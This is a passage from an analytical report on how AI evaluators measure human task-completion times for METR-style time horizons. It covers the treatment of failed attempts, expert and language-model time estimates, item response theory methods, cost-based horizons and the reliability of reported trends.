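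Giving up on a task after four failures in a row saves money on the tasks people are least likely to complete. If half of all attempts at a task succeed, the first four will all fail 6% of the time. If a fifth succeed, this happens 41% of the time. The rule therefore removes mostly hard tasks, which raises the human success rate on those that remain. Evaluators who use it should report the abandoned tasks as well as the completed ones.

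Sharing baselines spreads their cost over several evaluations. Kwa and colleagues reused human attempts from two earlier METR projects, HCAST and RE-Bench. But only the RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Sharing the tasks also makes them more likely to end up in a model's training data. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks private for this reason, so other evaluators can cite their human results but need their help to test a new model against them.

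Finally, evaluators can put more attempts where they are most uncertain. Suppose they want the most precise average they can get over several equally important groups of tasks. The best number of attempts for each group is proportional to:

σ ÷ √c

Here σ is how widely people's results vary within the group, and c is the cost of one attempt. A 40-hour attempt costs 80 times as much as a 30-minute one, so the long tasks should get as many attempts as the short ones only if their results vary about nine times as much. Evaluators need pilot attempts to estimate σ. If a group gets few attempts, they can't draw a separate conclusion about it. Someone who mainly wants to know about week-long tasks should spend the money on those, even though the overall average will be less precise.

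The value of extra attempts also depends on the claim. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The confidence intervals for models' time horizons became 14% wider, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore do little to improve the estimate of the trend. They also would not correct an error that shifts all the human times in the same direction, such as one caused by recruiting unusually slow people. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Paying a few people from a different pool to repeat some of the tasks would be a better way to detect such an error.

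## Measuring how long a task takes people

Evaluators who time people have to decide when to start the clock, which attempts to count and how to combine several people's times into one. The effects of these choices are easiest to see in METR's procedure for software tasks, because METR has published its data and other researchers have reanalysed them.

### METR's three sets of tasks

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) tasks range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a minute, to programming jobs that take many hours. RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems, such as making a model's training script run faster without changing what it does. SWAA (software atomic actions) covers single steps in a programmer's work, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

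| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 66 | 97 | 7 |
| Human time | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fixed at 8 hours |
| Baseliners | METR staff | Contractors | Contractors |
| Their goal | Answer correctly | Reach a target score quickly | Get the best score they can in 8 hours |
| AI success | A correct answer | The same target score | The average score of people who worked 7 to 9 hours |

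METR made SWAA because the oldest models in the study failed every longer task, so HCAST and RE-Bench could not measure progress before 2023. In replies to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who had written one of the tasks, METR researchers describe an early version of their chart that used only HCAST and models released within six months of one another. Extending its trend by just 12 months gave plausible time horizons from 30 minutes to two years.

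The contractors had about five years' professional experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents and generally had the same instructions and tools. METR paid bonuses for both success and speed. A program scored each result from 0 to 1, and METR counted an HCAST attempt as a success if its score reached the target.

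METR timed the SWAA tasks differently because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. Staff used a web page that started timing after they had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer. They made four attempts at each multiple-choice task and three at each fill-in-the-blank task, and METR dropped five candidate tasks that more than one person had failed.

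People made about 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, at 148 of the study's tasks. The study counts 169 tasks, one fewer than the three sets add up to. Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. For RE-Bench they measured how well people did in a fixed time, so the results don't show how long a person would need to reach a given standard.

For the other timed tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If three people need 1, 2 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 6.3 hours, but the geometric mean is 3.2 hours because the slow person has less influence on it. Kwa and colleagues chose it because people's times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary average does.

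### From human times to a time horizon

METR typically runs an AI system eight times on each task and records whether each run passes or fails, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its statistical model. It then fits the curve that it also used to compare fields, which can be written as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

As before, p is the system's chance of success, t is the task's human time (here in minutes) and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and α is its value for a one-minute task, where log₂(t) is zero. METR chooses the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 crossword puzzles counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

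At a success rate of 50% the odds are even, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The equation becomes α = β·log₂(t), which gives the time horizon:

t = 2^(α/β)

If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the system succeeds on 98.5% of one-minute tasks and has a 50% horizon of 2^7, or 128, minutes. It succeeds on 23% of 512-minute tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so at the 80% horizon α must exceed β·log₂(t) by ln 4, or about 1.39. This gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. In the original study, the models' 80% horizons were also four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

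The curve has only two numbers to fit, so it can't follow short and long tasks separately. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a system's 80% horizon can fall because the system improves on very long tasks. If the system in the example began to solve a few more very long tasks, β might drop to 0.5 while the 50% horizon rose to 150 minutes. The formula would then put the 80% horizon at 22 minutes instead of 26, although the system had not got worse at anything.

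A system's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Running the system again on the same task therefore adds little information, and estimating the horizon more precisely mostly requires more tasks.

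The horizon measures task difficulty and does not directly measure how long an AI system works. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### Times for a low-context worker

METR's baseliners were skilled but lacked context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use and that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. The programmer who maintains a program may guess the cause of a fault from similar past faults and know where in the code to look. A contractor has to work this out while being timed.

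METR timed contractors and maintainers on a few real problems in one of its own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer fixed an error message about a missing file in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes could be used without changes. A change to a statistical calculation took the maintainer 20 minutes. The contractor took 113, and the result still needed corrections.

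Kwa and colleagues then ran three AI models on the same problems. The models did about as well as their horizons would predict when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. This is why METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. If the ratio from this experiment held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take somebody who knew the project between 7 and 24 minutes. Half a dozen problems in one repository are too few to support a general conversion, but the result is a reason for managers to be careful about comparing an AI system's horizon with the working day of an established employee.

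Unfamiliarity slows people down even on tasks that need little background. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. To time only the work itself, an evaluator could start the clock after a practice submission, as METR in effect did for SWAA.

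### People who give up

METR's times leave out everyone who failed. Suppose that two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the two successes is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours. If the third person would have finished eventually, their time is unknown but longer than 8 hours, so the mean for all three is at least:

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 hours

Statisticians call the third time "censored", and standard methods can estimate an average from a mix of complete and censored times. If people's times are log-normal and typically differ by a factor of about 2.3, the most likely average for this task is 4.7 hours. METR's method would therefore rate the task at 60% of its probable length.

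Kwa and colleagues left failures out for two reasons. Including them would have required many more attempts to work out how the chance of success rises with time on each task. They also thought that many failures had causes that don't apply to AI, such as missing expertise, boredom or the pay scheme's incentive to move on. If the person in the example left after 8 hours for a better-paid task, 8 hours is still a valid lower limit. But if they were a database specialist given a graphics problem, their time is weak evidence of how long a suitable worker would take, and leaving it out is reasonable.

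The omission matters most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. It makes those tasks look shorter than they are, and so leads to underestimates of AI systems' horizons. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and have less confidence in the ratings of their longer tasks.

The time limit has a similar effect. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, METR in effect cut most attempts off at about eight hours. The notes compare two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. Counting only the people who finish within 8 hours leaves times spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours on both tasks, so METR's method would rate both at about 4 hours. With no time limit, the geometric means would be 4.8 hours and 39 hours.

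The success rates would distinguish the two tasks, since 78% of people would finish the first in time and only 7% the second. Evaluators should therefore publish every human time with the number of failures, how long each person tried and why they stopped. Readers can then tell a four-hour task from a much longer one that a few people happened to finish quickly.

ErnestScribbler reports that taking the failures into account raised AI models' horizons in METR's results by 28% to 47%, so a horizon of two hours would become roughly two and a half to three. The increase is about the same size as in the example above, where counting the third person's 8 hours raised the task's time by 41%. ErnestScribbler's correction is probably too large if many of the failures came from boredom or a mismatch of skills.

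Baseliners' failures also make it hard to say when an AI system has caught up with people. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their baseliners in the same way as for AI, and got only about 1.5 hours, even though the pay covered up to 8 hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless uses the baseliners' success rates to define an AI system's horizon as the longest task length, in human time, at which the system is more reliable than the baseliners. On this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

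Much of that difference arises because success rates fall as tasks get longer for both people and AI. The two curves therefore cross at a shallow angle, and a small improvement in the AI system moves the crossing point a long way. Once the system is more reliable than people at every length, the curves no longer cross. Unlike METR's measure, this one compares AI with people directly, but it depends entirely on the part of METR's data that METR trusts least.

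### Few attempts at each task

Even if every attempt succeeded, METR would have only a rough idea of how long each task takes. Its baseliners succeeded 286 times on about 80 of the longer tasks, or between three and four times per task. ErnestScribbler put the typical spread between people at a factor of about 2.3. If that is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean of n successes extends in either direction by a factor of:

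2.3^(1.96/√n)

With four successful attempts, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction, so a task rated at two hours might take the average qualified person anywhere from 53 minutes to four and a half hours. With two successes the factor is 3.2, and it would take 16 to bring it down to 1.5. Few evaluators can pay for 16 successes on a task that takes a day.

An AI system's horizon depends on all the tasks together, so errors in the human times largely cancel out if they are unrelated. This is why allowing for them widened ErnestScribbler's confidence intervals by only 14%. The errors therefore add roughly 30% to the variance METR had already counted, since 1.14 squared is 1.3.

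The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Two tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and METR has few long ones. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. The upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times as high, or about 21 hours. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate when it enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The interval narrowed even though METR only estimated how long most of the new long tasks take people. An evaluator with money for a hundred more attempts would therefore usually do better to spread them over new tasks than to repeat the old ones.

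### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's equation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The two statisticians, from the University of California, Berkeley, replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f:

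log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

The curve is the same for every AI system. It can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it can't fall. If METR's assumption were right, it would be a straight line.

The curve of AI difficulty against human completion time was nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Tasks that take people 3 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. A system whose horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold and the two jumps look the same on METR's chart.

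Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the curve could predict results it had not been fitted to. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group in turn. The flexible curve predicted better than a version of METR's equation on all 12 of their accuracy measures. They got the same result with a more elaborate model that estimates a separate difficulty for each task. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

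Part of the flat stretch may come from how METR timed people. If a baseliner spends several minutes on the instructions and the submission form, a task with 2 minutes of real work and one with 6 minutes may get similar times, and a confusing form can make an easy task take longer than a hard one. Human time is then a poor guide to difficulty in this range. The effect should fade on tasks of several hours, where a few minutes make little difference, and it hardly affects SWAA, where the recorded times exclude the general instructions. The switch from SWAA to HCAST may also contribute. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in AI success rates between the two sets, which differ in their baseliners and timing methods as well as in task length.

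For the strongest systems, the flexible curves and METR's nearly coincide, so Nguyen and Fithian's result mainly changes how progress looks in the years around GPT-4. But it also gives a reason for caution about longer tasks, because the curve may not be straight beyond 30 hours. If it is flat there, horizons could jump from a week to two months with little real improvement. If it is steep, they could seem to stall while AI systems were improving as fast as before.

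### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

In their replies to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, METR's researchers say they are most confident that time horizons on their tasks have grown exponentially, less confident about the exact doubling time, and less confident still about any particular model's time horizon. They are least confident about how well these findings apply to real software work. The reanalyses support that order, at least for the first three claims.

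The reason is easiest to see if the true human time of a task is related to the measured time t by:

true time = c·t^k

If METR's baseliners are all slower than they should be by the same proportion, then k is 1 and c is less than 1. Every horizon is too long by the same factor, but the doubling time doesn't change, because the factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another. The shared error in ErnestScribbler's analysis changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023, that error would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about five months.

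The doubling time changes if the error grows with the length of the task. If the true time is proportional to the measured time raised to the power k, the true doubling time is the measured one divided by k. Suppose that METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but that tasks rated at 8 hours really take 16, perhaps because so many people gave up on them. Then k is about 1.11, and the doubling time falls by only about 10%, from 131 days to 118. This fits ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

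A larger distortion of this kind may have occurred with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs for which annotators estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 70 days from it, compared with 143 days for their own tasks and recent models. They suspect that the annotators' times were too short for contractors, particularly on the easiest repairs. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth since then too fast. To explain the whole difference, k would have to be about 0.5, so that repairs whose estimated times differ sixteenfold differ only fourfold for contractors. METR's own repository may show the same pattern, although two problems are very little evidence. The contractor took 16 times as long as the maintainer on the 5-minute problem, but less than 6 times as long on the 20-minute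 one. Evaluators should time people with the same degree of familiarity on short and long tasks, because mixing degrees of familiarity can distort the trend as well as the level.

The level also depends on how METR fits its curves, and this matters more as AI systems solve more of the tasks in the set. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

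Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either. Their more elaborate model gives each AI system an ability score without reference to minutes or hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points almost coincided (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). The scores therefore show AI systems' progress on these tasks without converting it into human time. The result also suggests that METR's chart may be a better measure of general ability at software tasks than of how long those tasks take people.

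A trend that has been reliable so far may not continue. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. They fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. That error would matter much more to someone who needs a dependable system than to someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving.

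ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias with the published data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average baseliner would need, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. METR could check this by comparing how the same people did on short and long tasks. An evaluator starting a new baseline can avoid the problem by assigning qualified people to tasks at random, or at least by having each person attempt tasks of several lengths.

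## What to do when a task is too long to measure

When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the share of its tasks of eight hours or more that had measured human times fell from 43% (six of 14) to 16% (five of 31). Measured times are much more common for shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's figure instead of a measured time for 29% of all 228 tasks, or about 66. Of those, 26 were long tasks, so about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks, or one in five, lacked a measured time.

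By May, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, partly because human times were missing and partly because the best AI systems had begun to solve most of the tasks in the set.

### How saturation and missing times combine

To find a system's time horizon, evaluators need tasks that it usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed too few. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval stretches much further upwards because many shorter tasks showed that the system was at least fairly good, while very few long ones showed where its ability ended. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the result from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 probably dates from before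 METR corrected its curve-fitting in March.)

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for the long tasks are more often guessed. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR's confidence intervals don't account for errors in the estimated human times. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks, task families and AI runs, but treats each human time as exact. Suppose a system completes nearly every task rated below 16 hours and half of those rated at 20 hours. Its measured horizon will be about 20 hours, however long the tasks really take. If the tasks rated at 20 hours take people 10 hours, the measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, and nobody could detect the mistake from the AI results. Adding more long tasks would narrow the interval but would not correct the error if the same experts estimated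 the new times in the same way.

Errors that differ from task to task cause another problem. If an expert estimates that a 5-hour task takes 20 hours and a 40-hour task takes 10, a system may complete the supposedly longer task and fail the supposedly shorter one. The success rate then appears to fall more gradually with task length than it really does, which makes the 80% horizon too short relative to the 50% horizon.

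Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, built a model that handles measured and estimated times separately and uses only the measured ones to define the horizon. For recent leading AI systems, its 80% horizons were about twice METR's, though most of the differences were within the margins of error. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, so the treatment of estimates may not explain all of the gap.

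The choice of tasks can affect a model's measured time horizon as much as the task times do. When METR moved to the larger set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of these changes came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs, though METR had also moved to new testing software.

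Evaluators can't avoid the problem by combining short tasks into a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. In a single long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what was learned in the earlier ones, so evaluators can't work out the human time by adding up short attempts.

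### Expert estimates

Evaluators usually ask a specialist to estimate how long a suitable person would need. METR uses expert estimates when nobody has completed a task or too few people have. For some tasks, it instead uses the time someone took while testing whether the task worked. That time is measured rather than estimated, but it will be too short if the tester already knew the solution.

The best available figure for the accuracy of METR's estimates is second-hand. Barry recalls hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the baseliners' average, but he isn't certain of the details.

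If the figure is right, and estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the typical error is a factor of about 3.7:

3^(1/0.84) ≈ 3.7

Here 0.84 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the average that contain 60% of a bell curve. The 95% range extends by a factor of about 13 in each direction, so a task estimated at 20 hours might take from an hour and a half to more than six weeks of full-time work. People's own times differ by a factor of about 2.3, so a single successful attempt would be as informative as two or three independent estimates.

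Estimates for long tasks may be less accurate than they appear, because evaluators can check an estimate only when somebody has finished the task, and finished tasks tend to be shorter and more straightforward.

If errors were independent, they would largely cancel across the 26 long tasks whose times METR estimated, and the average would typically be off by about 30%. But experts tend to make the same mistakes, such as forgetting how long it takes to install the software or picturing someone who already knows the project, and asking more experts with the same habits doesn't remove that kind of error. Mercor's experts, for example, overestimated the average time for a sample of professional tasks by about a quarter.

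An evaluator can check whether the time estimates share an error by timing people on a sample of the tasks. One successful attempt at each of ten randomly chosen long tasks would give an average ratio of measured to estimated time, typically accurate to within a factor of 1.6 given the spreads above. If the tasks took 20 hours each, half of all attempts succeeded and pay was $100 an hour, the check would cost about $40,000 in pay, compared with about $312,000 for three successes on each of the 26 tasks. The ratio would still leave out people who gave up, so the evaluator should also record how long they tried.

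### Records of work and competitions

Sometimes people have already done a task for other reasons. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks that were made from competitions and give different kinds of evidence about human performance.

Cybench consists of challenges from four hacking contests, in which competitors search for a hidden piece of text. It records how long the first successful solver took on each challenge, from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours. These times come from people working under competitive pressure, and they cost the evaluator nothing. But they are the fastest entrant's times, not a typical entrant's. If 100 equally able people started together and their times varied by the usual factor of 2.3, the first would finish in about an eighth of the typical time. The recorded times can also be too long, because competitors may have worked on other challenges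 first.

MLE-bench uses 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. Its records show how well people did but not how many hours they worked. Liu and colleagues turned each competition they used into three tasks: making a valid entry, beating the median on the public leaderboard and winning a medal. The median gives a human score from people who chose to compete, without the cost of recruiting them. However, the same leaderboard may include people who worked for two months and people who spent only an evening.

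Workplace records have a similar weakness. A company may know that a change took three weeks from request to delivery without knowing how many hours anyone spent on it. Its employees also know the project, so even accurate timesheets would understate the time needed by someone new to it. These records are most useful for checking estimates. If the fastest of many contestants took 24 hours, an expert's guess of 10 hours for a typical person is almost certainly too low.

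### Inferring human times from AI results

BRIDGE itself is a method for predicting human times from the successes and failures of AI models. It uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that a model completes a task is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. A task that only the strongest models complete gets a high b, and a model that completes such tasks gets a high θ. Not every model has to attempt every task. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the possible model-task pairs.

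These difficulties have no natural unit, so the next step is to relate them to minutes. Liu and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks to fit a straight line:

log(h) = slope × b + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, so if a task takes people one hour, a task two units harder should take about five hours. Once this relationship is fitted, anyone with enough AI results on another benchmark can use it to estimate human times for that benchmark's tasks without testing people.

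The line fitted to METR's tasks had an R² of 0.81, meaning that difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. A fit this close is easier to get when tasks run from one second to 30 hours, as these do, because even a rough measure can separate seconds from hours. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the typical error for one task would be a factor of about four, similar to that of an expert estimate.

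Liu and colleagues also report that their predictions agreed well with the time bands annotators gave the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. This is useful evidence from outside METR's set, but the bands are broad (one covers one to four hours) and are themselves estimates.

The main danger is circularity, because evaluators want human times as an independent scale for AI performance and BRIDGE derives those times from AI performance. In METR's comparison of fields, for example, AI systems did far worse at operating a computer by sight than at software tasks. Because BRIDGE infers long human times from model failures, it would rate a two-minute computer task that most models fail as taking several hours, and the results would hide the models' weakness.

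The same problem makes the trend that Liu and colleagues found a weaker confirmation of METR's. They found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. But they used METR's human times to set their scale, and their data included METR's own AI results. They also fitted a straight line, which misses the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

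The method is also of little use for the tasks that most need it. When every model fails a task, the results show only that it is harder than anything the models can do. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved. BRIDGE is therefore best for estimating missing times for tasks that are of the same kind as those already timed and that fall within the range at least some models can complete. Evaluators shouldn't use its predictions to judge whether a new kind of work is easier or harder for AI than for people.

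### Asking a language model

Language models can estimate human completion times at almost no cost. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used this method for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, because there was no money to pay people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each estimated how long a median AI researcher would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 17 tasks.

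The instructions were more detailed than those many human estimators get. They described an imaginary researcher who knew the standard software but not the task, worked alone, and could search the internet but not use AI. The researcher had an ordinary graphics processor and five scored submissions. The prompt also included programs that AI models had written for the task, with their scores, to help the estimator judge how hard each level was to reach.

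The four models' estimates still differed, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, and Claude Opus 4.5's were usually the lowest. The benchmark's creator had estimated three of the tasks before looking at the models' answers. The creator's estimates were lower than the models' by a factor of 3 at the 25% score and by a factor of 8 at the 95% score. The creator thinks the models' estimates for the harder levels make too little allowance for human ingenuity, because a person with weeks to spare could simulate extra data or label examples by hand. Nobody has timed a person on any of the tasks, so neither set of estimates has been checked against a measured time.

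Based on the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours, and horizons doubled every 4.8 months. Adjusting those estimates to match the creator's made the horizons 3 to 8 times shorter and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The adjusted horizons were close to METR's, but the creator suspects this is a coincidence.

The 38-hour figure has a confidence interval of 22 to 62 hours, which is narrower than METR's interval for the same model. This is misleading, because the interval mainly reflects which of the 17 tasks happened to be in the set and doesn't cover the possibility that all four estimators were wrong in the same direction.

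The results also suggest that human time is a poor scale for these tasks. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator calculated it from the high scores than from the low ones. If equal human times meant equal difficulty for AI, the two horizons would match. The creator suggests that a 95% score on one task may need a clever idea, while a 50% score on another may need a lot of routine code. AI would have a large advantage on the routine code even if both took a person equally long. Adjusting the times to match the creator's guesses widened the gap between the two horizons.

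A language model's guess at how long a task takes a person is good enough for sorting tasks into rough groups or choosing which ones to give to people. To calculate a time horizon, evaluators should first test the same prompt on tasks with measured times, including some long ones. The model that estimates times should also not be one of the models being tested. The WeirdML study used GPT-5.2 for both.

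### Measuring cost instead of time

Other tasks have no natural end, because people can always improve the result further. For these, METR has proposed comparing what people and AI systems spend to make the same improvement. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they get equal results. The AI system gives better value below that budget, and people do above it.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's first case, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150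 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed, which a record of only the successful steps would not show.

METR then had six AI models work on the code as it stood in March 2026, after 78 steps. Each run had a budget of $10,000 for the model and its experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At METR's rate, $3,300 of human work would make training about 1.3% faster. All of these models are now several releases old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

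The measure has three advantages for long projects. It gives credit for partial progress. It includes the cost of computing as well as labour, which matters when one experiment can cost more than a day's pay. Evaluators also need only the cost of a small improvement, so nobody has to repeat two years of work.

But that cost still depends on an estimate of human time, which METR stresses is very uncertain. If a 1% improvement takes people 32 hours instead of 16, a model that stops improving at 1.5% could have a horizon of about $7,200.

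A cost of $2,500 for each 1% improvement doesn't fit METR's total of $250,000 for the human effort. Training became 33 times faster, which takes about 350 successive improvements of 1%, and at $2,500 each these would have cost nearly $900,000. One possible explanation is that the early improvements were much cheaper than the later ones. If so, people starting from the same highly optimised code as the AI models might have paid more than $2,500 for each 1%, and the true horizons would be longer.

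Costs can also help when people won't work without AI. Human baselines proved impossible to get for MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Becker and colleagues met the same reluctance on much shorter tasks, and the longer a task is, the more a programmer loses by doing it without AI.

An evaluator could instead let baseliners use AI as they normally would and add up the cost of both:

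total cost = hours worked × hourly pay + spending on AI

If an engineer earning $100 an hour works for 30 hours and uses $400 of AI, the task costs $3,400. This figure accounts for skill, since an expert's hour costs more than a beginner's but usually achieves more. It also works when several people share a job and it would be hard to decide whose time to measure. A manager could compare it directly with the cost of an AI system that completes the task alone.

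Like any baseline made with AI, this one goes out of date when a better or cheaper model appears. Evaluators would have to date each baseline and keep results from different periods separate. Adjusting an old baseline for lower AI prices would not be enough, because someone with today's models might delegate work that people did by hand a year ago.

A combined cost also can't show how much people and AI each add, so evaluators would still need some unaided attempts. METR expects that people who used AI wisely on the speedrun could do better than either alone, but notes that in some of its earlier work people did worse with AI than without it. METR's November pilot, in which everyone used AI, could become a cost baseline if METR recorded the AI bill as well as the hours people worked.

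### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published its first major extension of the time-horizon tasks since January. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as more open-ended than the originals and, by METR's estimates, much longer. Kinniment and colleagues say in their paper's title that the capabilities they study "are getting harder to measure", and an appendix covers estimating difficulty and making baselines.

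Time horizons have continued to grow, with the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

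The claim about a working week depends heavily on those estimates. It presumably refers to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and the tasks that determine it are the ones people are least likely to have completed under timed conditions. A shared error of the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. The gap between the WeirdML creator's estimates and those of the four language models suggests that a shared error could be larger.

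The long-run doubling time is again more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles ten times in three years. If the estimated times had made the latest horizons twice as long as they should be, the correct count would be nine doublings, or one every four months. The earlier points on the trend also depend mostly on shorter tasks, for which METR has many more measured times.

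The same error can change the conclusion when the comparison covers only a few months. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February. If GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled about every four months. If Astra's true figure was 20 hours, it doubled only about every nine and a half months, which would look like a sharp slowdown. Estimates of long tasks therefore can't show whether progress has recently sped up or slowed down, even when they are good enough to show rapid growth over several years.

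Timing a few people on tasks near 40 hours would do more to test the claim about a working week than collecting many more completion times for short tasks. Until then, anyone who reports a horizon of this length should say how many tasks of about that length people have completed while being timed, and show how the result changes if all the time estimates are too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

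## Comparing work that experts must judge

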